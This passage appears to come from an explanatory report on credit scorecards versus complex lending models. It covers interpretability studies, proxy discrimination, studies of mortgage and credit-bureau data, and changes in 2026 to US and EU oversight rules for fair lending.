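A fair-lending examiner would probably do better than these participants, who saw few applicants and were not at first told to look for unfairness. But recognising a women's college isn't always enough to detect discrimination. One participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but still did not know how to tell from the charts whether the model was discriminating.

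Clearer explanations seem to help people notice open discrimination. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) used several kinds of chart to explain biased loan models to 818 non-experts. The models used sex as an input. People perceived more bias and trusted the model less with the charts they understood better. But *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports that the participants who received the most explanatory information were the most likely to rate an unfair model as fair and the least likely to identify what was unfair about it. The two results are compatible because a chart can be clearer without containing more information. A lender that gives a reviewer a scorecard and 50 pages of documentation may be adding information without making the model clearer.

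None of these experiments directly tested whether people can predict a model's effects across a population. Goyal and colleagues showed people a model's decisions on ten applicants, then asked whether the model was fair. A direct test would give people a scorecard and ask them to estimate, for example, the approval rates for applicants under 30 and over 60 before seeing any results.

### Would trained readers do better?

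Most of these participants were lay people paid a few dollars, so the results may not apply to bank validators, who have training, time and software and can ask the builder questions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that data scientists or subject experts might behave differently.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a technology company examine a model that predicted people's incomes. Six had a generalised additive model, which works like a scorecard but gives each input a curve instead of a few steps. The other five had a complex model explained with SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs. The researchers had planted several faults in the data. For example, they had changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predictions jump at that age, and included education twice in different forms.

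Four of the 11 participants noticed the problem with age, and three noticed the repeated education input, which makes each version of education look less important than it is. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues the researchers were looking for, but rated their confidence in their understanding at 5.6 out of 7. One participant with the additive model saw the jump at 38, admitted not knowing the reason, and concluded that it "makes sense".

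In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, those with the additive model read the charts more accurately than those with SHAP. The researchers also scrambled the input names for some respondents, so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. People with the additive model were then more sceptical than people with SHAP. This is some of the best evidence that a readable form helps with checking. Yet few respondents voiced any suspicion, and about two-thirds thought the model was ready for use. Scrambling the names made no significant difference to that judgement.

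People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. This supports the validators' objection, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

Other studies of trained readers are small. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested a new kind of additive model on 25 people, asking what each input contributed and how predictions would change. The 13 who called themselves advanced or expert did better with it than with the alternative, but their accuracy was only 65.4 percent. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), ten machine-learning practitioners used explanations based on weight of evidence, the quantity that scorecard builders calculate for each bin. Most used them successfully but struggled with how common each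 outcome is before any evidence is considered. On a scorecard, someone who overlooked this might take a positive entry to mean that an applicant is safe, when it only means safer than average.

In the study by Lumadjeng and colleagues, the 14 finance and risk professionals chose the rule that gives only directions in 57 percent of cases and the scorecard or tally in 29 percent. The AI researchers chose the scorecard or tally in 72 percent. These preferences don't show which version the professionals would check most accurately.

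No published experiment appears to have tested whether working validators or loan officers can predict a scorecard's effects on different groups, an ability the strong claim relies on.

People whose job is to look for discrimination don't seem to rely on that ability. Staff at regulated lenders interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) described testing models for discrimination, using methods that varied widely between firms. At one institution, staff compared a model's predictions for black and white borrowers with the two groups' past default rates to see whether the model would widen the existing gap.

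## Simple and complex models compared on credit data

A lender that has to test its scorecard for discrimination anyway could run most of the same tests on a neural network. The scorecard is still the better choice if it is nearly as accurate, or if it leads to disparities that are smaller or easier to correct. Some researchers have argued about the choice between them in general terms, and others have fitted both kinds of model to the same loans.

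### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should not use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives if an interpretable model would perform as well. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if it is secret. A commercial credit score can therefore be a black box even if it is a short table of points.

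Rudin says logistic regression often predicts about as well as neural networks or random forests when the inputs are meaningful and the data is well prepared. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. The team gained more by interpreting its results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them. A builder who noticed that the six-row card awards points for leaving out an income could make the same kind of correction.

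Rudin also argues that explaining a black box afterwards is a poor substitute for using a readable model. An explanation can't match a complex model everywhere, because then the lender wouldn't need the model. If the explanation matches for 90 percent of applicants, it is wrong about the other 10 percent, who could all belong to one minority group.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and said the tool depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. That is a fair objection to a claim about how the tool calculates its scores. But an input correlated with race can act as a proxy for it, so even a fully accurate account of the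 calculation could leave out the effect on black defendants. Rudin suggests calling results like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. Anyone looking for group disparities needs such summaries, even for models they can read.

People also have more chances to make mistakes with complicated models. COMPAS has more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1 percent of them, 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 6 percent for a scorecard with six rows. A black box is also harder to combine with outside knowledge. Many judges may not realise that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, whereas a loan officer can see that a scorecard has no row for the job an applicant starts next month.

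Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin mentions credit scoring as a possible area for the stricter rule.

These premises are mostly about accuracy and knowing how a score was calculated. Rudin adds that bias can be much easier to detect and debate in an interpretable model, which is the weak claim. But a lender could accept the whole argument and still adopt a readable scorecard with a large proxy effect.

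### Are linear models always more interpretable?

Two years earlier, Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had questioned whether linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks. The answer depends on what "interpretable" means. In Lipton's terms, it could mean that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time (*simulatability*), that every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning (*decomposability*), or that the builder can prove how the training procedure behaves (*algorithmic transparency*).

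The six-row card does well on simulatability, since we scored an applicant with it by hand. Its training is also well understood, because a logistic regression normally has a single best set of weights. Decomposability is more doubtful. Every row has a plain description, but Lipton warns that weights depend on which other inputs the model includes. For example, flu vaccination could appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also accounts for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

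A linear model with a thousand inputs is no longer simulatable, and a small neural network could be easier to work through. A linear model also loses decomposability if it uses heavily processed inputs, such as the logarithm of this quarter's average balance divided by last quarter's. Lipton says linear models often need such inputs to match neural networks, which can work with nearly raw data. This is a problem for Rudin's first premise, because Rudin compares the models on data that has already been processed. A lender might keep the accuracy and the linear form but end up with rows that mean little to a reader.

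*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) supports the common view with a formal definition. It counts one class of models as more interpretable than another if questions about its predictions take less computation to answer. One such question is how few inputs would have to change to reverse a refusal. Ranking a scorecard's rows by how many points the applicant could gain is enough to answer it, but for a neural network, a computer may have to try a huge number of combinations. The paper proves that linear models and decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks in this sense, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP. This is the unproved conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their answers are to check.

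*No silver bullet*, a reply to the case for interpretable models, argues that people who inspect such models by eye can't generally find explanations that are both correct and free of unnecessary parts. The applicant we scored at 582, with a cut-off of 595, shows the difficulty. The highest possible score is 658, so the lender refuses anyone who loses 64 points or more. This applicant loses 39 on credit use and 21 on a late payment, which together aren't enough to guarantee a refusal. Adding either the income (9 points) or the debt ratio (7 points) is enough, so a letter explaining the refusal needs to list the first two facts and only one of the others. Anyone with the table can work this out in a minute, so the objection is less serious for a short scorecard than for a long one.

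Rudin and Lipton also disagree about what happens when people know the rules. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve a credit score without becoming more able to pay, for example by asking for higher credit limits. On the six-row card, our applicant would be approved if credit use fell from 62 to 45 percent, and raising the limits by 38 percent would do this without changing the debt. Rudin replies that people can usually game a score only because someone designed it badly. A lender that agreed might replace the credit use row with one for debt relative to income.

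### The same mortgages under both kinds of model

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) compared simple and complex models on 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013. Mortgage lenders must report applicants' race, so the researchers could link it to the loan records. They counted borrowers as defaulting if the borrowers fell at least 90 days behind within three years.

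The simple model was a logistic regression that divided credit score, income and the ratio of the loan to the home's value into bins, much as a scorecard does. It also had separate weights for each state and year, which brought the total to about 100. Its form is transparent, but few people would want to work through it by hand. The complex model was a random forest, and neither model used race as an input.

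The random forest predicted better. On loans set aside for testing, the share of the variation in defaults that it explained (R²) was 14.3 percent higher. This counts against Rudin's first premise, though Rudin could reply that a comparison on fixed data leaves out the improvements people make after interpreting a simple model.

*Predictably unequal?*, the researchers' summary for general readers, reports that about 65 percent of white and Asian borrowers looked less risky under the random forest than under the logistic regression, compared with about 50 percent of black and Hispanic borrowers.

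Fuster and colleagues then simulated a competitive market to see how this would affect approvals and prices. Each simulated lender charges a borrower the lowest interest rate at which it expects to break even. A higher rate also makes default more likely, so for some risky borrowers no rate breaks even, and the lender refuses them. The table gives the results, with interest rates in percentage points above or below the market average:

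| Borrowers | Approved, logistic regression | Approved, random forest | Interest rate, logistic regression | Interest rate, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | +0.022 | +0.060 |

The complex model approves more borrowers in every group. The approval gap between white and black borrowers narrows slightly, from 12.6 to 11.8 percentage points, and the gap between white and Hispanic borrowers stays at 4.7. But the difference in interest rates between black and white borrowers grows from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points. On a debt of $200,000, this raises the difference from $210 to $300 a year.

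Some of this increase comes from people whom only the random forest approves, since lenders charge them high rates. Newly approved black and Hispanic borrowers would pay about one percentage point more than the market average. The gap also grows among people whom both models approve, where the average rate falls from −0.10 to −0.12 for white and Asian borrowers and rises from −0.04 to −0.03 for black and Hispanic borrowers.

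So a regulator who cares most about access to mortgages might prefer the random forest, and one who cares most about equal prices might prefer the logistic regression. Neither regulator could have learned about this trade-off from the weights. The results come from a simulated market and from borrowers whom lenders had already approved in the years after a financial crisis, so the exact sizes of the effects may not carry over to credit cards or other periods.

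### Flexibility and triangulation

A complex model could affect groups differently for two reasons. It might capture real patterns in repayment that a simple model misses, which Fuster and colleagues call *flexibility*. Or it might infer people's race from combinations of other inputs, which they call *triangulation*.

A hypothetical lender has two equal-sized groups of customers, A and B. In each group, half are paid weekly and half monthly, and half repay their loans weekly and half monthly. In group A, 60 percent of customers repay on the same schedule as their pay, compared with only 20 percent in group B.

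A scorecard with one row for pay and one for repayment can't capture a mismatch between the two, because it scores each row separately. It predicts the average risk, 11 percent, for everyone. A complex model can learn that people with mismatched schedules default 13 percent of the time and the others 8 percent. The table shows two sets of true risks that would lead to exactly these predictions:

| Borrowers | Number | Scorecard | Complex model | True risk if schedules matter | True risk if only the group matters |
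|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, schedules match | 300 | 11% | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| Group A, mismatched | 200 | 11% | 13% | 13% | 5% |
| Group B, schedules match | 100 | 11% | 8% | 8% | 17% |
| Group B, mismatched | 400 | 11% | 13% | 13% | 17% |

If schedules matter, the complex model predicts everyone's risk correctly, and its advantage comes from flexibility. If only the group matters, the complex model uses a mismatch as a proxy for membership in group B, and so overstates the risk of mismatched people in group A by 8 percentage points. In both cases, the average predicted risk rises to 12 percent for group B and falls to 10 percent for group A.

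Switching from the scorecard to the complex model could reduce or increase approvals in group B, depending on the cut-off. If the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 12 percent, the scorecard approves everyone, while the complex model approves 60 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. If the cut-off is 10 percent, the scorecard approves nobody, while the complex model still approves 60 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B.

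Fuster and colleagues had data on borrowers' actual race, so they could estimate how much triangulation mattered. They first added race to the logistic regression and let its effect vary with the other inputs, then switched to a random forest that also used race. Inferring race can't improve a model that already includes it, so triangulation can account for at most the improvement from the first step. That step supplied about 8 percent of the total improvement in AUC and in R², and 31 percent of the improvement in precision, the share of predicted defaults that are real. On every measure, most of the improvement came from the random forest's flexibility.

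The researchers also used the same inputs to predict whether a borrower was black or Hispanic. They describe the random forest as "strikingly better" at this than the logistic regression. That description fits R², which rose from 0.062 to 0.081, but the AUC rose only from 0.749 to 0.753. A simple model could already pick up most of the information about race in these inputs. In the published article, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) again attribute the larger differences in interest rates mainly to flexibility. Banning complex models to stop them from inferring race would therefore address the smaller cause.

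A simple model can create a proxy effect that a fuller model would avoid. If a builder leaves savings out to keep the scorecard short, and one group has less saved, the remaining inputs can stand in for that group, as area X did. Adding a row for savings could fix this, so the example is a stronger reason to include important inputs than to use neural networks.

### Requiring simplicity or auditing complexity

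If complex models predict better but may widen disparities, a regulator could ban them, or allow them and check their effects. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares these two policies. In its theory, a lender builds a model, and a regulator with somewhat different aims can't examine all of it. The regulator can either require a model simple enough to read completely or allow any model for which a short summary looks acceptable.

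The summary is a linear regression that describes the complex model's scores using a few inputs. A general summary uses the inputs that best describe the scores overall, while a targeted one uses those most closely related to the regulator's concern. For example, credit use might explain much of the variation in scores but hardly differ between groups. Account age might explain less but differ a lot between groups, so a regulator worried about group disparities should look at it.

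Blattner and colleagues prove that full transparency can be the best policy only if the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe simply than the difference between that model and the lender's preferred one. Suppose predicting default well takes 200 inputs, but the lender and regulator disagree only about how three of them should count. Checking those three is better than giving up the other 197. But if six inputs predict default almost perfectly and the lender could distort a complex model in hundreds of ways, the regulator should insist on the six-input model. In practice, simplicity is best when a simple model is nearly as accurate as a complex one, or when the regulator and the lender want very different things.

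They tested this on credit bureau records, using more than 200,000 borrowers and over 500 inputs to train the model. The complex model used boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The table shows how much more often the lender approved non-minority than minority applicants under each policy:

| Policy | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
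| No restriction | 4.5 percentage points |
| Linear regression with a few inputs | 3.5 points |
| Complex model, general summary | 0.9 points |
| Complex model, targeted summary | Close to zero |

Requiring a simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made predictions considerably worse, while the audited complex models still predicted well. Complex models with the right checks also did better than simple ones for a regulator who wanted scores to remain accurate in a bad economy.

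This is good evidence that simplicity alone doesn't remove a disparity. It is weaker evidence against scorecards, because a scorecard with carefully chosen bins would probably lose less accuracy than a linear regression with a few inputs. The audited models' advantage may also come partly from the regulator's pressure for a smaller gap, and a regulator could put the same pressure on a lender that uses a scorecard.

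*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) suggests that such pressure could work on a simple model. It used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2 percent of borrowers defaulted within a year. The lender's inputs included app use and psychological test results as well as ordinary credit data. Applicants' membership in a disadvantaged ethnic and economic group was inferred from their surnames and postcodes.

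| Model | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression, reweighted | 0.723 | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Boosted trees, trained to hide group membership | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Reweighting makes some past borrowers count for more than others during fitting, so that defaults are equally common in both groups. It raised the logistic regression's ratio above the four-fifths guideline and lowered its AUC by 0.011. For the boosted trees, a second model was trained to predict people's group from the first model's internal calculations, and the first model was penalised whenever the prediction was correct. A third remedy changed the neural network's decisions on applicants near the cut-off and raised its ratio to 0.81.

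Several of the paper's figures don't fit together, so they should be treated with caution. The paper reports a weight for group membership in the logistic regression, although it says that group membership was not an input. The reported approval gap of 5.7 percentage points and ratio of 0.67 imply approval rates of about 12 and 17 percent. A model that approved so few people could not have been right about 78.5 percent of applicants, as the paper reports, when about 85 percent of them repaid. The paper also describes the logistic regression's probabilities as well calibrated, but their average squared error was 0.162, and predicting a 15.2 percent chance of default for every applicant would have given a lower error of 0.129.

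Better evidence, such as the Federal Reserve's scorecards, also shows that a simple model without protected attributes can produce a large disparity. The finding that complex models reduce the adverse impact ratio is less secure, because in the much larger mortgage study the ratio of black to white approvals rose from 0.86 to 0.87 with the random forest.

### When the credit file is the problem

Some unfairness comes from the data and remains whichever model a lender chooses. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied how well VantageScore 3.0, a commercial credit score, predicted defaults by people who applied for mortgages. They linked the credit files of 50 million people to property records and marketing data. For applicants without a mortgage, they measured defaults on other debts, such as car loans.

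The score's AUC was 7 to 9 percent lower for minority and low-income applicants than for others. For example, a 7 percent reduction from an AUC of 0.80 would give 0.74.

Noisy scores can keep people from getting loans even if the scores are right on average. Suppose two groups are each made up of half safe borrowers, who default 5 percent of the time, and half risky ones, who default 15 percent of the time. A score labels people "good" or "bad", and it labels 90 percent of the first group correctly but only 70 percent of the second. People labelled "good" then default 6 percent of the time in the first group and 8 percent in the second. A lender that knows these rates and accepts default risks of up to 7 percent will approve half of the first group and nobody in the second, although the two groups are equally likely to repay.

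Blattner and Nelson considered two possible causes of the lower accuracy. The model might suit some groups badly, for instance because it fits the majority's repayment patterns, or the files might contain less useful information. To test the first, they built their own models from hundreds of inputs. They fitted separate models for each group and also tried giving minority borrowers more influence on the fit. Neither change narrowed the accuracy gap much, whether they used logistic regression or machine learning.

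Differences in credit files explained about half of the accuracy gap. Minority and low-income applicants more often had few loans, short histories, past defaults or only one type of account. Most of the remaining gap was among people with no recorded defaults. Blattner and Nelson think this may reflect differences in which defaults lenders report and in how predictable people's defaults are.

They also simulated mortgage approvals and estimated that making scores equally precise for all groups would cut the disparities in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whose true risk already justified acceptance. These estimates depend on assumptions about the market, including that risks and errors follow bell curves, but they suggest that a lender could do more for these applicants by adding rent or utility payments to their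 files than by replacing a scorecard with a neural network. The problem isn't visible in the scorecard, which shows how many points a short history earns but not how reliable the resulting score is.

### What makes complex models harder to oversee

Complex models remain harder to examine than scorecards, partly because they have more possible interactions. A scorecard with six inputs has 15 pairs of inputs, while a complex model with 500 inputs has 124,750, any of which might affect a group in a way that neither input does alone. A lender can still measure the overall disparity, but finding its source takes much more work.

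Complex models can also change even when the data hasn't. Lipton notes that linear models have a provable solution, while nobody can guarantee where the training of a neural network will end. Two networks trained on the same loans from different random starting points can be equally accurate but give particular applicants different results. A logistic regression fitted twice to the same records with the same inputs normally has the same weights both times. A lender that retrains a neural network should therefore test each new version for disparities, even if it has changed nothing else.

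The unfaithful explanations that Rudin warns about matter most when an applicant acts on them. In the pay-schedule example, suppose the lender refuses someone who is paid weekly and repays monthly. The complex model predicts a risk of 13 percent, 2 percentage points above average. An explanation method such as SHAP would attribute 1 of those points to the weekly pay and 1 to the monthly repayments. An applicant who acted on both reasons might find a job with monthly pay and switch to weekly repayments. Their schedules would still be mismatched, so the predicted risk would still be 13 percent. This can't happen on an ordinary scorecard, where changing two rows always adds the points the table gives for each.

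## How much oversight the rules ask of simple models

Regulators could reasonably ask less of a lender that uses a scorecard, because a scorecard is easier to examine than a neural network. They can base the amount of scrutiny on a model's form, for example by exempting any scorecard with ten rows or fewer, or on its use, for example by requiring tests of every score that decides who gets a loan. US and EU rules combine the two approaches, and the US rules changed considerably in 2026.

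### Whether a scorecard counts as a model

On 17 April 2026, three US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should check their models. They are the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. Under the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the amount of checking depends on a model's *inherent risk* and its *materiality*. Inherent risk comes from the model itself, and rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. Materiality depends on how much business relies on the model and how important its purpose is.

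The six-row scorecard would have low inherent risk because it is simple. But a bank that used it to run $20 billion of credit card lending should treat it as highly material and check it thoroughly. Another bank that used the same scorecard only for a few musical instrument loans might call it immaterial, in which case it could list it among its models and do little more than monitor its performance.

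That seems a sensible balance between form and use, but it applies only to what the supervisors call a model. They define one as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. They exclude "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets", and fixed rules not based on such theories. The 2011 definition did not require complexity, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

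A scorecard with fitted weights is better read as a model than as simple arithmetic, though a bank could argue otherwise because using the card only means adding six numbers. The card's points come from a logistic regression on thousands of records, and its total estimates the odds of repayment. The supervisors also apply their principles to "traditional statistical and quantitative models". If the printed table were exempt, a bank could escape the guidance by printing the weights of any regression. However, the supervisors don't define "complex", and Orrick suggests that banks review which of their tools still qualify as models.

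A scorecard like Earnest's, whose staff picked the weights, has a better claim to exemption because no statistical theory produced its points. Exempting it would be perverse, since nobody has shown that such points predict anything. The supervisors do recommend comparing predictions with outcomes when a model relies heavily on expert judgement, but a bank would first have to accept that its scorecard is a model. The guidance could therefore miss the simplest systems, and it also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the supervisors considered too new and fast-changing.

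Being covered by the guidance also matters less than it once did. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. Orrick notes that they expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, up from an earlier threshold of $1 billion.

The OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models on the same day. That bulletin discussed how banks build and use credit scores, and its appendix covered both financial safety and legal compliance, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The replacement covers models in general and has no section on credit scoring.

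### How a biased card can pass validation

The supervisors define model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences". They don't specify whose finances they mean, but their examples are the bank's own losses, errors in its accounts and poor decisions about its risks. An applicant whom a scorecard wrongly refuses also suffers financially, but under this definition a bank might count that harm only if the refusal cost the bank money, for instance through a lawsuit.

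*Outcomes analysis*, a standard check in the guidance, compares a model's predictions with what happened. In the mixed world of the area example, the model passes this check because its predictions for area X and for everywhere else match the actual default rates. A bank using only this check could miss that the model overstates the risk of group 0 members in X and understates that of group 1 members elsewhere.

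A validator would need data on group membership to discover proxy discrimination, and nothing in the guidance calls for that data. The words "applicant" and "discrimination" do not appear in the text. Bank supervisors can reply that discrimination has separate laws and examiners, in which case the reason to test for it has to come from fair-lending law.

### Why the CFPB dropped the effects test

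Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognised disparate impact from 1977 under the name "effects test". An official comment warned that neutral factors in a credit scoring system could be challenged under this test. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test and the warning, effective 21 July 2026.

In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws that also prohibit certain *effects*. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit law has no such phrase, and the agency objects that the 1977 rule relied on congressional committee reports instead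 of the law's own text.

The agency also worries that fear of liability leads lenders to consider race when they design their policies, which the Act is meant to prevent. It adds that uncertainty about group effects may deter lenders from adopting new or cheaper methods. Opponents replied that the agency had given no examples of lenders considering race for this reason. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments came from individuals, and most commenters opposed the change.

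The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out that the Supreme Court praised the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, its 1971 ruling that established disparate impact in employment. The NCLC argues that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it wrote the credit law's prohibition. Other critics compare the credit law with the section of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans. That section has no wording about effects either, but in 2015 the Supreme Court held that it permits disparate-impact claims.

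The agency answers that the Court barely explained this part of its decision, and that a neighbouring section of the housing law does mention effects. The comparison still seems the critics' best argument, because it concerns lending and similar wording. But a court that gives most weight to the text could accept the agency's distinction. According to commenters, one federal appeals court has held that the credit law covers disparate impact, and two others have assumed so without deciding. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

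Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, DC, but did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit, in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They also challenge the rule's other changes, including new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

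### Which rules on unequal effects remain

Which law still applies depends on what the loan is for and where the borrower lives. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home-equity lines and loans for home improvements. The federal housing department, HUD (2026), has proposed repealing its regulations on discriminatory effects, but borrowers could still rely on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, the main protection is now state law, which varies in strength.

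A lender that used area X in one scorecard for every kind of loan could face these rules:

| Use of the scorecard | Main basis for a disparate-impact claim |
|---|---|
| Home-equity line, any state | Fair Housing Act |
| Credit card, New York | State fair-lending law |
| Credit card, Mississippi | Federal credit law, if a court rejects the CFPB's interpretation |

New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful in the state. Mississippi is the only state with no credit discrimination statute, according to NCLC. The same laws would apply if the lender used a neural network, because their coverage depends on the loan, not the model.

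Federal enforcement is also shrinking. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026. The OCC has removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley.

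Some states are trying to make up for the federal retreat from enforcement. Fourteen attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil-rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). California's legislature passed a bill that would let the state increase its own enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). The Earnest settlement shows that a state can pursue a lender over a single row of a scorecard.

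### What a lender gains by testing

Weaker enforcement gives lenders less financial reason to test their scorecards. Suppose a lender thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its scorecard has an unjustified disparity, and a 10 percent chance that such a disparity would lead to a case costing $2.5 million, the size of Earnest's settlement. The expected cost is $50,000, so the lender should be willing to spend up to that amount on finding and fixing the problem. If the chance of a case falls to 1 percent, that limit falls to $5,000.

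A readable scorecard does little to change this calculation, because it saves money only after the lender has paid to measure a disparity and wants to trace it to a row of the scorecard.

The area example shows a limit to the argument, made by supporters of the new rule, that lenders don't need the threat of liability because they already want to lend to everyone who will repay. The lender would profit by approving the group 0 members in area X, but it can't legally use their group to distinguish them from their neighbours. It would have to find another input that does so, and it might never know to look if it hasn't tested the scorecard by group.

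The new rule still bans intentional proxies, but it also makes a lender's test results a legal risk. Claims will now need evidence of intentional bias, such as emails and other documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). An internal report that identifies a proxy could be used as such evidence.

The risk may be greater for a readable model. A lender that learns that one row of its scorecard has a large proxy effect knows what to change, so keeping the row could look deliberate. If the model has 1,500 interacting inputs, the lender can more plausibly say it never found the source of the disparity. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against testing, even though knowing about an effect isn't the same as intending it and one report probably wouldn't prove a case. Some lenders asked the agency to confirm they could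 keep inferring applicants' race for compliance checks, which suggests they were worried about this.

Another commenter predicted that banks' compliance programmes would hardly change, because states and private plaintiffs could still bring disparate-impact claims. That is plausible for a national bank, which usually wants one scorecard it can use everywhere, but less so for a lender that makes only personal loans in a state with weak laws.

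### Use and form in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases its requirements on what a system is used for. It treats AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Among other duties, providers of these systems must manage risks, examine their data for possible biases, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

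However, a system's form can determine whether the Act applies at all. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to *infer* from inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions. A regression infers a scorecard's weights from past loans, but the finished card only adds points. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude some systems that do only basic data processing. They mention linear and logistic regression in a passage about established optimisation methods.

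Lenders could cite that passage to argue that their scorecards are exempt. But it doesn't deal with credit scoring specifically, and it would be odd for lawmakers to list credit scoring as high-risk and leave out the most traditional way of doing it.

Whether scorecards are exempt matters because the Act's high-risk duties apply either in full or not at all, while the American guidance adjusts its demands by degree. If they are exempt, a lender that replaces its six-row card with boosted trees takes on every high-risk duty, including the duty to examine its data for bias. Keeping the card would leave the lender with none of these duties under the Act, even if both models use area X as a proxy.

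European data-protection law gives applicants rights that depend on how a lender uses a score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that had refused to tell a rejected loan applicant in detail how it calculated scores. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A credit bureau therefore can't avoid these rules just because the lender formally makes the final choice. This applies whether the score comes from a table of points or a neural network.

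In February 2025 the court held that such an applicant must receive an intelligible explanation of how the scoring company actually used their data. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. If the scoring company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

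A scorecard makes this duty easy to meet because the lender can read from the table which changes would have brought approval. But a fully correct explanation can still leave a proxy hidden. A member of group 0 in area X would learn that living elsewhere would have brought approval, but not that the model overstates their risk because most of their neighbours belong to group 1.

### Whether simple models deserve lighter rules

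The best argument for lighter rules is that simple models take less work to check. If the card's six inputs had five bins each, there would be only 15,625 possible combinations, and a computer could score them all in a moment. A validator could then confirm that more late payments never raise the score and that nobody gains by withholding an answer. Scoring every combination is impossible for a model with 500 inputs. An applicant can also contest a scorecard's decision more easily. If the lender wrongly recorded a late payment, the applicant can see that the error lowered the score by 21 points and decided the outcome.

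Lighter rules for readable models might also encourage lenders to choose them. If a simple model and a complex one require the same paperwork, a lender has little reason to give up the complex model's extra accuracy. Small banks would benefit most, because they spread the cost of validation over fewer loans. Blattner and colleagues' theory supports preferring a simple model when it is nearly as accurate as a complex one.

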